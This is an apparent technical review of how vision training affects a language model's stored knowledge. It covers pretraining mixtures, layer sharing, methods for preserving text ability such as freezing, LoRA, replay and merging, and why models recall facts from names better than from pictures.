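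*More Than Seeing* ran the opposite test, keeping the captions and replacing the pictures with blanks. The error in predicting plain text was almost identical with and without pictures, with differences ranging from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaging −0.006%. The models did use the pictures, since blanking them out made caption prediction about 8% worse at the largest training budgets.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, found the same split in another way. They trained every model on 50 billion tokens of text and added up to 200 billion tokens of image data. In models trained to describe the images, language scores dropped slightly and perplexity got a little worse, which the researchers attribute mainly to the style of the captions. In models trained to generate images, language scores only fluctuated a little.

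#### Less text is a different problem

Some apparent harm comes only from training on less text. In another set of runs in the same study, every model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and only the mixture changed. Text perplexity was 19.27 when 10% of the tokens were text, 15.98 at 50% and 15.48 at 90%. The model with 10% text trained on 100 billion text tokens and the one with 90% trained on 900 billion, so this result doesn't show that images damage text ability.

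Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much more computation a mixed model needs to predict plain text as well as a text-only model. It needs 4.7% more with one image or caption token for every ten text tokens, 9.8% more with two, and 16.9% more with three. Adding those tokens to the same amount of text would raise computation by 10%, 20% and 30%, so the mixed models reached the target with somewhat less text. In the last case, for every 100 units of computation the text-only model used, the mixed model used about 90 on text and 27 on images and captions.

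Wu and colleagues found that image data helped text prediction a little, while Tong and colleagues found that captioned images hurt it. The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of text they trained on. Wu and colleagues included documents with pictures among the paragraphs, which read much like ordinary web pages. Tong and colleagues left such documents out. Wu and colleagues also used far less image data relative to text.

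### Competition for the same weights

A model has a fixed number of weights, which must store what it learns from images as well as from text. If they can't hold everything, its text ability could decline even if the training data contained no captions.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this by making the images gradually harder. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, while the baseline trained on the text alone. Most of the image training involved generating images without a text prompt, which largely rules out captions as a cause.

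| Images added to the text | Change in text perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain single-colour backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The researchers concluded that simple pictures help language and complex ones compete with it, but the evidence for competition is weaker than it looks. In the 1-trillion-token runs, nine models with the same 50% share of text but different kinds of image training had perplexities from 15.98 to 16.06, with no clear trend. The penalty for photographs is about as large as that 0.08 spread, and the study used a single random seed, so the penalty could be noise.

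The gain from plain backgrounds is too large to dismiss that way, but it can't come from new knowledge, because a picture of one solid colour contains no information about the world. It probably comes from some effect on the training process that the study doesn't identify.

#### Sharing and separating the layers

The models in that table already had some protection. Text and image tokens shared the attention layers but went through separate feed-forward layers. The same study then varied which parts the two kinds of token shared:

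| Parts shared by text and images | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Everything | +0.272 |
| Attention and final normalisation, with separate feed-forward layers | −0.211 |
| Final normalisation only | −0.045 |
| None of the three | About 0 |

Sharing all components between text and images made the model worse at text than if it had never been trained on images. Separating only the feed-forward layers made it better at text than it would have been without image training, but separating more than that removed most of the gain.

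However, this test used the plain backgrounds, because the researchers wanted very simple data that would make the differences between designs as visible as possible. The test therefore doesn't show that separate feed-forward layers make photographs helpful to text. In the earlier table, photographs slightly hurt text even though the model already had separate feed-forward layers.

Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar comparison with real text and images. Giving each kind of token its own feed-forward layers lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. Some of that improvement may come from extra capacity, since the separated model has 2.3 billion weights in total and the shared one has 1.5 billion, although each token uses 1.5 billion in both.

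They also tried a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small feed-forward blocks and learns which ones to use for each token. The model could send images and text through the same blocks, but most blocks ended up specialising in text, especially in the early layers. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. If text also has its own blocks in the middle layers, images would bypass much of the stored knowledge. This is still a guess, because the mixture-of-experts study didn't test closed-book recall.

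Another of their experiments shows a trade-off between image generation and text ability. They changed how training balanced image errors against text errors, without changing the data. Image generation improved with all three image encoders they tried, but text perplexity got worse by 0.18 to 0.30.

#### Finished models

Most vision-language models built from a finished text model send image and text tokens through the same feed-forward layers, so they are closest to the "everything" row above. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) took models that could already handle images and trained them on new tasks. Training the language model raised scores on the new tasks by 31.8 points and lowered scores on other tasks by 23.3. Training only the vision encoder raised new-task scores by 9.6 points and lowered the others by 10.8.

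The study traced much of the forgetting to a change in what the models tended to output, so a model that seems to have forgotten may still hold the right answers. After learning to count objects, for example, a model became more likely to produce numbers in general. This shift grew when the feed-forward layers were trained and stayed close to zero when only the attention layers were.

Competition for space may also explain why bigger models seemed to lose less text ability and better-trained ones more. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), which studies text-only models, the better a model of a given size fits its original training data, the more of that fit it must give up to learn something new. A larger model would have more spare room, which fits the PaLM-E results.

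### What perplexity can say about facts

Much of this evidence is about perplexity, which averages over every token in a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

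Most tokens in a text have little to do with facts, so a serious loss of knowledge may barely change perplexity. Suppose 1 token in 100 is a name, date or place that the model can only get right by knowing a fact, and image training halves the probability it gives to every one of them. A perplexity of 16 would rise to only 16.11. A model that has picked up the style of captions can also score worse on web text without losing any facts. Perplexity is good at detecting a general collapse, like the one in the smallest PaLM-E model, but poor at detecting a loss limited to facts.

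The benchmark averages have a similar weakness, because they can hide a large drop on one test. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests language with 11 benchmarks, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but reports only their average, even in its appendix. The largest PaLM-E model's score on TriviaQA fell by 6.8 points. The same drop would lower an 11-test average by 0.6 points, and the paper's average already varied by 1.3 points across the nine runs with 50% text. Wu and colleagues found little change in their average of 16 tests, which also include TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but the same drop would lower that average by only 0.4 points.

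### Learning from scratch and training a finished model

A model trained from scratch on text and images has no base language model whose knowledge it could forget. Experiments on such models show how well a model learns text while also learning images. These models train on text throughout, whereas a finished language model that is then trained mostly on images gets little further text training.

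Some of the findings should still apply to finished text models. If captions pull a new model away from ordinary text, they probably do the same to a finished one, and shared feed-forward layers use the same weights for text and images in both. The effects may differ greatly in size, though. Tong and colleagues limit their conclusions to training from scratch, and note that separating the weights for text and images has also worked when developers extend finished text models.

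The learning rate and the share of plain text in training are the explanations with the most direct evidence, because Jin and colleagues varied both on an already trained text model and measured the result with a knowledge exam. PaLM-E is consistent with the explanation about plain text, since almost none of its training examples were plain text and its two smaller versions lost much of their text ability.

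## Which training choices keep old knowledge while adding vision?

Developers can protect a language model's text ability by freezing its weights and adding new layers, limiting how far image training moves the weights, mixing plain text into the training data, averaging the old weights with the new ones afterwards, or introducing images before text training is finished. Only freezing guarantees that text-only answers stay the same. The evidence for the other methods comes from benchmark scores.

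### Freezing the language model

GLM-5.2's frozen language model receives image vectors from a projector, in the same sequence as the words. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, instead has new layers inside a frozen language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, describes how they work. The new layers use cross-attention, in which each text token draws on a separate list of image vectors instead of on the tokens before it:

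$$h' = h + \tanh(g)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(h, V)$$

Here h is the model's internal state at a text token, V is the list of image vectors, and g is a trained number called a gate. The gate starts at zero, so the new layer adds nothing until training changes the gate's value. A second gated layer then processes each token separately and passes the result to the next frozen layer. Within the language model, training updates only the new layers and their gates.

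The model can skip the new layers when a question has no picture, so its text-only answers don't change, as with a frozen model behind a projector. Meta used a similar design for Llama 3.2 Vision (2024), which adds cross-attention layers to a text-only Llama 3.1 model and leaves the text weights unchanged.

This guarantee doesn't apply to questions that include a picture. Image vectors change the model's internal states, which caused GLM-5.2 to start answering without reasoning first.

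The main drawback of cross-attention is weaker vision. *CASA* (2025) measured this by converting Qwen2.5-VL, which inserts image vectors into the text sequence, to cross-attention. The study trained only the new layers and the last blocks of the vision encoder, for 25,000 steps. Scores on image benchmarks fell by 6.8% on average. Because Qwen2.5-VL had already been through image training, the experiment doesn't show how much text knowledge the design preserves.

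Using a frozen language model and a small projector, Lee and colleagues reached 71.4% on MMMU, the easier exam from which MMMU-Pro derives. Two unrelated frontier models gave nearly identical results. But skills missing from the training examples, such as comparing two images, did not appear at any model size. This may be due more to the training data than to freezing.

*Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work for the claims that frozen models do worse than fully trained ones and cannot learn a task from examples in the prompt. The second claim can't be true of every frozen design, since Flamingo, a frozen model, was designed to learn from a few examples.

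### Letting the weights change a little

Developers who want stronger vision can let the weights change but limit how much they change. One way is to use a low learning rate. Another is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. The add-on is the product of two thin matrices, so it can express only a limited range of changes.

In *WINGS*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested these options on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, a text-only model from Alibaba. They used the same image-training data each time, with either CLIP or SigLIP as the vision encoder. Wings is their own design.

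| Test | Base language model | All weights trained (CLIP) | LoRA (CLIP) | All weights trained (SigLIP) | Wings (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.9 | 50.8 | 59.7 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| RACE-High | 71.1 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 60.0 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 55.9 | 54.3 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 50.1 | 54.3 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| MMMU (with images) | | 34.6 | 32.3 | 35.1 | 39.9 |
| ScienceQA (with images) | | 74.3 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 78.8 |

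Training all the weights lowered the MMLU score by about 10 points. LoRA lowered it by 1.2 points but gave the worst image scores in the table. Wings lost almost nothing on MMLU and had the best image scores, but it did little for GSM8K and was the worst on ARC-Easy. Vicuna, the weaker model in the same study, lost less than a point on MMLU even when all its weights were trained. This supports the idea that better-trained models of a given size have more knowledge to lose.

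Zhang and colleagues designed Wings after studying more than 100 vision-language models. At each layer they measured how much attention went to the text before the image and how much to the text after it. This gave two curves across the layers, and they computed the correlation ρ between them, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{attention shift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\rho]$$

The shift is near 0 when the two curves rise and fall together. Models with a larger shift tended to do worse on text-only tests. But the shift can't directly cause the wrong answers on those tests, because measuring it requires a picture in the prompt and text-only questions have none. More likely, large changes to the weights cause both the larger shift and the wrong answers.

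Wings adds two small modules, a visual learner and a textual learner, beside the attention step in every layer:

$$\mathrm{Att}_{\text{Wings}} = \mathrm{Att}_{\text{main}} + r_V L_V + r_T L_T$$

The visual learner L_V adds information from the original image vectors to the model's current state, and the textual learner L_T does the same with the original text vectors. A router, a one-layer network that takes the attention weights as input, sets their proportions, r_V and r_T. As with Flamingo's gates, the learners add nothing at the start of training.

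The team first trained only the projector and the visual learners, on about a million examples. They then added the textual learners and the router and trained on about 600,000 instructions, this time updating the language model too, at a learning rate of 0.000002. The standard LLaVA-1.5 recipe uses 0.00002, ten times as high.

Wings changes the language model's weights, so it can't guarantee that any particular fact survives. Its low learning rate may also explain much of the text ability it preserves. When Zhang and colleagues varied the rate, a lower one preserved text ability but hurt image scores, and a higher one did the reverse. Visual learners on their own preserved only a little text ability and lowered image scores.

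### Softening the training target

Srivastava and colleagues treated image training as a continual learning problem, in which a model must learn new tasks without losing earlier ones. They trained nine base language models with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Five got worse at text overall and four got better. Most of the damage was to text generation, where the average LAMBADA score fell 5.3 points. The average across four tests of language understanding barely changed.

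Soft Targets worked best in this setting. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1. Soft Targets instead aims for 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, each wrong token gets a target of about 0.0000002. Training then no longer pushes the correct token's score up without limit. The researchers suspect the method works because it preserves the scores of unlikely words, which a model needs when it generates open-ended text.

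On Pythia 2.8B, a small open text-only model, ordinary image training lowered scores by 9.2 points on LAMBADA and 1.7 on the understanding tests. Soft Targets recovered about 8 and 2 points respectively, nearly all of the loss, and left image scores almost unchanged.

LAMBADA scores are weak evidence about stored facts, but the study also ran TriviaQA and WebQuestions on the smallest Pythia model (160 million parameters). Ordinary image training lowered the model's scores on these two tests and LAMBADA by 40% to 64%, and Soft Targets reduced the drop more than the other remedies in almost every case. A model that small can answer few trivia questions even before image training, so the result may not hold for larger models.

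Soft Targets is also sensitive to its settings. On the 160-million-parameter model, a target of 0.9 instead of 0.99 kept nearly all the text ability, but the average image score fell from 10.6 to 1.6. The method failed when the image data came in four stages, one task type at a time. A 410-million-parameter Pythia lost 10.9 points of text ability with Soft Targets and 7.7 with ordinary training. Combining Soft Targets with LoRA and replaying 1% of the earlier image examples cut the loss to 2.8.

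Srivastava and colleagues also found that base models already tuned to follow instructions lost less when vision was added, but they can still end up with lower scores. On LAMBADA, Pythia 1.4B fell from 49.0 to 40.9, while its instruction-tuned version rose from 33.8 to 34.8. The tuned version still finished about 6 points lower because instruction tuning had already lowered its score by about 15 points.

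### Replaying text

Text replay means mixing text-only examples into image training. *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (2026) calls this the prevailing solution. One of its examples is DeepSeek-VL, whose developers gradually raised the weight of image data but kept text above a set minimum. The paper argues that replay only repairs damage that image training keeps causing, and proposes changing the architecture instead. Replay is also hard to carry out because, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, many developers haven't released the text they trained on, and the full collections would be too large to choose from easily.

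The Basque study, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, included a text-only test, BertaQA, made up of trivia questions with an emphasis on Basque culture. The researchers added 29,000 text-only instructions to the image data, four-fifths in Basque and the rest in English, which made up 17% of the total. This narrowed the gap between the multimodal models and their base language models on BertaQA, but a considerable part of it remained.

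The added examples were general instructions rather than trivia, so they probably helped the models keep or use their existing knowledge instead of teaching them the answers. The researchers suspect they used too little text, because earlier work with larger models found that replay could remove the drop. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that LaVIT lost less text ability when plain text made up more of its training data.

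Replay can also help vision. In the Basque study, a model whose image examples were all in English got much better at answering Basque questions about pictures after the researchers added Basque text. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that a text-heavy mixture matched the usual image-heavy ones across 12 text and image datasets, with as little as half the training tokens. Much of the image data in a typical mixture may therefore be unnecessary. But matching an image-heavy mixture is weak evidence that a model has kept its factual knowledge, since image-heavy training causes the losses.

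A related method uses the base model's predictions instead of replaying its training text. In *LinguDistill*, the base language model acts as a teacher, and the vision-language model trains to match its predictions. The teacher can't process images itself, so the vision-language model passes it the stored attention data for the image at each layer. *LinguDistill* applies this training only to examples that depend heavily on language, to avoid disturbing skills such as reading text in images. Developers discard the teacher after training, so the final model is no larger.

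The method restored text scores to the average level of the starting vision-language model, which had already been through one round of image training.

### Merging the old weights back

Developers can also repair a model after image training without training it further. They have two values for every language-model weight, one from before image training and one from after, and can take a weighted average. Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025), in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, write this as:

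$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{vision}} + a\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the base model and image training moved it to 0.70. With a = 0.1, the merged weight is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68, so merging reverses a tenth of the change.

Ratzlaff and colleagues merged Mistral back into the LLaVA model built from it. They left alone the weights that differed least between the two models and moved the others by a fraction a of the difference. Their printed formula has the wrong sign, because it adds a multiple of the vision weight minus the base weight, which would move the weights away from Mistral. But the merged models' text scores get closer to Mistral's as a grows, so the software must have moved the weights towards Mistral.

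| Test | a = 0 (LLaVA) | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.95 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.8 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 59.0 |
| HellaSwag | 59.7 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | 32.8 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
| RACE-High | 44.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 74.0 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| GQA (with images) | 55.1 | 59.8 | 14.1 | 0.0 | |
| VizWiz (with images) | 51.3 | 64.4 | 13.4 | 0.7 | |

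With a = 0.1, six of the seven text scores that image training had lowered regained about two-thirds or more of the loss, and only RACE-High did not improve. Three of the five image scores also rose, but some of that rise probably comes from answer format. The score on MMBench, an image exam, jumped from 40.6 to 66.3 at a = 0.05, and such a small change is unlikely to have improved vision that much. At a = 0.5, the model could barely answer GQA or VizWiz questions.

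Takmaz and colleagues found a smaller benefit from merging in very small models trained on 100 million words. Merging helped most early in image training, and again late, when grammar scores had begun to fall.

#### Choosing which changes to keep

Yu and Ananiadou tried the most extreme merge, replacing the whole language model with its base version and keeping the trained encoder and projector. This restored all the text ability but destroyed much of the visual ability. The Mistral model's score fell from 64.8 to 3.4 on GQA and from 55.8 to 0 on ScienceQA. The Llama 3 model's GQA score fell less, from 66.0 to 37.2.

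Lee and colleagues got good vision from an unchanged language model, but their projector had trained with that exact model. In LLaVA, the projector and language model change together in the last stage of training, so the final projector produces vectors that suit the changed model. Some of the failed answers were refusals in which the model replied that it couldn't see the image, and others named things that weren't among the options. Answer format may account for part of the drop, because Mistral kept 61.2 of its 78.8 points on the English version of MMBench.

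Yu and Ananiadou suspected that a few neurons with large changes hold most of the new visual ability, while small changes spread over many neurons do most of the damage to text. Their Locate-then-Merge method has three steps:

1. Add up the sizes of the changes to each neuron's weights, and select the neurons with the highest totals.
2. Across the whole model, keep only the largest individual changes and reset the other weights to their base values.
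3. For the selected neurons, either put back all the original changes or scale up the surviving ones until they match the neuron's original total.

For example, suppose image training changed four of a neuron's weights by 0.30, −0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, a total of 0.40 ignoring signs. The second step might keep only the 0.30. If the neuron is among those selected, the third step either restores all four changes or scales the 0.30 up to 0.40 to match the original total.

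The third step, restoring the neurons that had changed most, matters for vision. In one test, ScienceQA accuracy was 0% with the whole base model, 7% after the second step and 52.6% after the third. But the full method was only slightly better than a plain weighted average. On Llama 3, plain averaging raised the average text score from 57.1 to 61.4, and the best neuron-level version raised it to 61.9. Both had an average image score of 63.9. On Mistral, the neuron-level version scored 0.9 higher than plain averaging on text and 0.4 lower on images. Differences this small could be due to chance.

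#### Does a merge show that the facts were still there?

A merged model contains part of the base model, which holds the facts, so recovery after a merge doesn't show that image training had only suppressed them. At a = 0.95 the merged model is nearly the base model, so its recovery is no evidence of suppression.

A small a is more informative, because a merge with a = 0.1 keeps 90% of the change from image training. Suppose the base model gives the right answer a score of 2.00 and its closest rival 1.50, and image training changes these to 1.70 and 1.75, so the model now answers wrongly. If the scores move in proportion to the weights, the merge gives the right answer 1.73 and the rival 1.725, which corrects the error. This works because the right answer had kept most of its score and trailed by only 0.05. If image training had lowered its score to 1.00, the same merge would raise it only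 to 1.10, and the model would still answer wrongly.

The large recovery at a = 0.1 therefore suggests that many of the lost answers were narrow losses like this. This assumes that scores move roughly in proportion to the weights, which may not be true in a large network. Merging must also do more than restore lost answers, since the merged model beat both LLaVA and Mistral on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

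A stronger test would change a fact in a copy of the base model, using the kind of editing that Meng and colleagues developed, and then merge that copy into the vision-language model. If the merged model still gave the original answer, the vision-language model must have held that fact. Neither merging study ran this control, and most of the recovery they measured is in reasoning and exam skills.

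### Bringing in images earlier

All these methods assume a finished language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* asks whether developers should wait that long. The researchers gave every model a total of 1 trillion training tokens and varied how many text-only tokens came first, from none to 800 billion. The rest of the training was half text and half image tasks. The totals follow from that design:

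| Text-only tokens at the start | Total text tokens | Total image-task tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 200 billion | 600 billion | 400 billion |
| 400 billion | 700 billion | 300 billion |
| 600 billion | 800 billion | 200 billion |
| 800 billion | 900 billion | 100 billion |

A longer text-only phase improved text scores a little, but the gains had nearly stopped by 600 billion tokens. As the phase got longer, scores fell steadily on most kinds of image question and on every measure of image generation. The researchers conclude that early training on images is necessary. However, the model that started on images last also had a fifth as much image data as the one that started first, so the decline in vision isn't purely an effect of timing.

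A further experiment removed that difference. Models first trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text, then all received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training. The feed-forward layers for images started from random values in every run. Models that had trained longer on text produced weaker signals from those layers, both during training and when they later processed images. They also directed less attention to the image, especially in the middle and deep layers, and had smaller vectors for the markers around each image.

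The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model can often guess an answer from the text alone, so training does less to develop its vision. The pattern holds across all these measures, but weaker signals don't necessarily mean worse vision. The models were also small, with 2.3 billion weights. Lee and colleagues got strong exam scores from a much larger finished model, so starting late doesn't rule out good vision.

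The same study tried training on text, image description, and image generation one at a time, in all six orders. It kept the budget of 1 trillion tokens, half of it text. No order did as well on the image tasks as joint training. Replaying earlier data at a rate of 12.5% helped slightly but left the models far behind joint training.

This replay rate is close to the 17% in the Basque study, which also gave only a partial recovery. In the timing runs, half of the training data was still text after image training began, and text scores held up whether images came early or late. The amount of text mixed in with the images therefore probably matters more for preserving text knowledge than when the images start.

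## Why can a model know a fact in text but miss it when shown a picture?

The methods in the previous section protect answers to text questions, but a vision-language model can keep all of those answers and still fail on the same facts when a picture replaces a name. For example, it may place the Perito Moreno Glacier in Argentina when the question names the glacier, but give the wrong country when shown a photograph and asked about "this glacier". To answer the picture question, the model has to recognise the glacier and then recall the fact about it. Researchers call these two steps hops.

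When a vision-language model gets a question about a picture wrong, it can look as if image training erased the fact. Separating lost knowledge from failed access takes three scores: the original language model's score on text-only questions, the vision-language model's score on the same questions, and the vision-language model's score when a picture replaces the name. Comparing the first two shows whether image training damaged text knowledge. If the third is lower than the second, the problem is access, because the same weights produce the fact when given the name. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, each of which reports only two of the three scores for any one model.

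### The same model, asked by name and by picture

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built the PopVQA dataset to separate recognizing an entity from recalling facts about it. It has 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions for each. The researchers first asked each model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked every question about those entities in two forms, one that named the entity and one that referred to the picture. For example, they asked who Robin Williams's spouse is and who the spouse of the subject of the image is.

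| Model | Entities recognised | Correct from the name | Correct from the picture | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

The paper's headline drop of 18% is in percentage points. When shown a picture instead of a name, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 39% of what it could answer from the name. Image training can't have erased those facts, because the trained model still stated them when given the name. When asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, models often named that person instead, which also points to a problem with recalling the fact after recognizing the person.

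Pictures can also contain clues to the answer. A player in a French national team shirt probably speaks French, so the model can guess the language without recalling anything about the player. Qwen2-VL did better on paintings when given the picture than when given the title (44.5% versus 27.6%), which Cohen and colleagues attribute to better guesses. Without the paintings, its average drop from text to pictures would be about 7 points instead of 4.3, and on celebrities alone the drop was 12.5. The small overall gap therefore understates the model's difficulty in accessing facts from pictures.

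Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven models using a stricter filter on the questions. They kept a question only if the model could name the picture's subject and answer correctly given both the name and the picture. They also dropped questions the model could answer from a meaningless image, such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, models got 84.7% right from the name alone and 42.05% from the picture alone.

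The filter makes the score from names high by design, so 84.7% doesn't measure how much the models know. The average also includes some arithmetic, such as adding 17 to a handwritten digit. That task had the widest gap, 98.7% from text against 31.3% from pictures, and involves no stored facts, so the gap for facts alone must be somewhat smaller than the average. But the models also did worse from pictures on landmarks, food and everyday objects.

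Two of the seven models were versions of InstructBLIP, which keeps its language model frozen during training, so image training could not overwrite anything in it. Both still did worse with pictures than with text. But the evidence on facts is thin, because at most 190 questions per factual dataset passed the filters for either model.

The gap persists in newer models. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,090 dishes, instruments, festivals and other cultural concepts. Scores on encyclopedic questions fell by 8.5 to 27.5 points when a picture replaced the name. GPT-5.2 had the largest fall, from 67.7% to 40.2%. The study kept concepts that a model failed to recognise, and GPT-5.2 scored only 44.6% when asked to name the concepts from pictures, so much of its fall comes from failed recognition.

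Nikandrou and colleagues also found that increasing a model's size improves its answers to text questions more than its answers to picture questions. Going from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to the 32-billion-parameter version raised the score on encyclopedic questions by 14.7 points when the question named its subject, but by only 4.2 when it showed the subject in a picture.

### Fourteen models against a text baseline

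Venhoff and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 14 vision-language models. GPT-4.1 wrote 15,000 questions about entities in Wikipedia pictures. Each model first had to name the entity, and the researchers discarded the question if it got the name wrong. They continued until each model had 1,000 valid questions, then asked the same questions in text, with the entity's name.

The table shows the scores, in percent, from the name and then from the picture. The last column shows results for the same test with a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step.

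| Vision-language model | Who answered from the name | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41 → 23 | 46 → 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Llama 3 8B | 41 → 24 | 45 → 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama 2 7B chat | 30 → 19 | 35 → 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 2 13B chat | 44 → 28 | 45 → 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Mistral Large 2 | 68 → 56 | 72 → 71 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral NeMo | 41 → 36 | 45 → 48 |
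| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 30 → 28 | 35 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 49 → 53 | 52 → 56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 → 31 | 42 → 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | The same model | 75 → 71 | 79 → 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same model | 66 → 63 | 70 → 70 |
| GPT-4o | The same model | 77 → 73 | 79 → 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | The same model | 46 → 46 | 53 → 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | The same model | 40 → 40 | 41 → 46 |

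Eleven of the 14 models did worse from the picture when answering directly. The two Gemma models scored the same either way, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat its base. The paper lists changes as relative percentages, which look much larger than the differences in points. LLaVA-MORE fell 18 points, from 41 to 23, which the paper lists as 43.9%. Each row uses its own set of 1,000 questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Llama 3.1 8B scores 41 in one row and 36 in another.

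The last five rows are the easiest to interpret because the researchers asked the same model twice. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 4 learned from images and text together, so if their gaps of 3 or 4 points are real, they can only come from difficulty accessing facts, not from overwriting. With 1,000 questions, a gap that small could be chance in any one model, though all three went the same way. Llama 3.2 Vision's 5-point gap can't come from overwriting either, because Meta froze its text weights.

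For the other eight models, the baseline is a separate text model, so the gap could include facts the model lost as well as facts it kept but failed to retrieve. In the two LLaVA-1.5 rows, the baseline is the Llama 2 chat model, but the real base is Vicuna, so the gap could also include differences between those two models.

PopVQA provides a check because it compares each model only with itself. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell 39% on PopVQA when a picture replaced the name, and it scored 37% below the Llama 2 chat model in Venhoff and colleagues' test. The two versions of LLaVA-MORE lost 43% and 47% on PopVQA, compared with 44% in Venhoff and colleagues' test. If image training had erased many facts from these models, the gap between them and a text-only model should be clearly larger than the gap between their own scores with names and with pictures. The two gaps are about the same size. The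 tests used different questions, so some of the close match is luck, but this is good evidence that most of LLaVA's shortfall on pictures comes from failing to access facts it still has.

### How a picture misses the layers that hold the fact

Venhoff and colleagues propose an explanation based on the order of the layers. In text, the tokens of a name enter the model in a form that fairly early feed-forward layers can use to supply facts about the entity. A picture enters as vectors that are very different from word vectors. In three LLaVA models, the cosine similarity between a projected patch and a word vector averaged 0.06 to 0.08 in absolute value, where 1 would mean the same direction. Later layers gradually turn the patches into something that identifies the entity. By then the computation has passed the layers that would have supplied the fact, and a transformer can't go back to them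 while producing a token.

They tested this in three ways. One was attribution patching, a faster approximation of the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL. For 100 questions that a model answered correctly, they ran it once normally and once with noise added to the name or the picture. They then estimated how much each layer's output contributed to the damage:

$$a_{\ell}(t) = \left|\sum_d G_{\ell}(t,d)\left(H^{\text{clean}}_{\ell}(t,d) - H^{\text{noisy}}_{\ell}(t,d)\right)\right|$$

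H is the output of a feed-forward or attention step in layer ℓ at token t, in the normal and noisy runs, and d is the number of values in that output. The gradient G measures how much the gap between the two runs' predictions changes with each value. A high score means that restoring this output would do a lot to bring back the original prediction.

In the base language models, as in GPT-2 XL, the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle and late layers at the last token scored high. In the three LLaVA models tested, only the middle and late layers at the last token were active. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing on pictures, used both sets of layers for pictures and names.

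Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it got wrong and its text baseline got right. They saved the baseline's early feed-forward outputs at the name tokens and used them to replace LLaVA's outputs at a chosen stretch of its input. This recovered 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% when they placed the outputs at a random position. A third method, back-patching, recovered 13%. It copies the picture's internal states from later layers into earlier ones so the early layers can process them.

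The contrast between 35% and 16% probably overstates the benefit of choosing the right place. LLaVA has no name tokens to overwrite, so the researchers picked the position that would push the model most strongly towards the baseline's answer. That answer was correct in all 100 cases, so the method used information about the correct answer that the random version lacked. The researchers also reported the best range of layers out of several they tried.

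Because the patched outputs came from the text model, the recovery shows that LLaVA's later layers can use a fact they receive, but not that its own early layers still hold that fact. The best evidence that they do comes from PopVQA, where the same LLaVA models answered many more questions when they had the subject's name.

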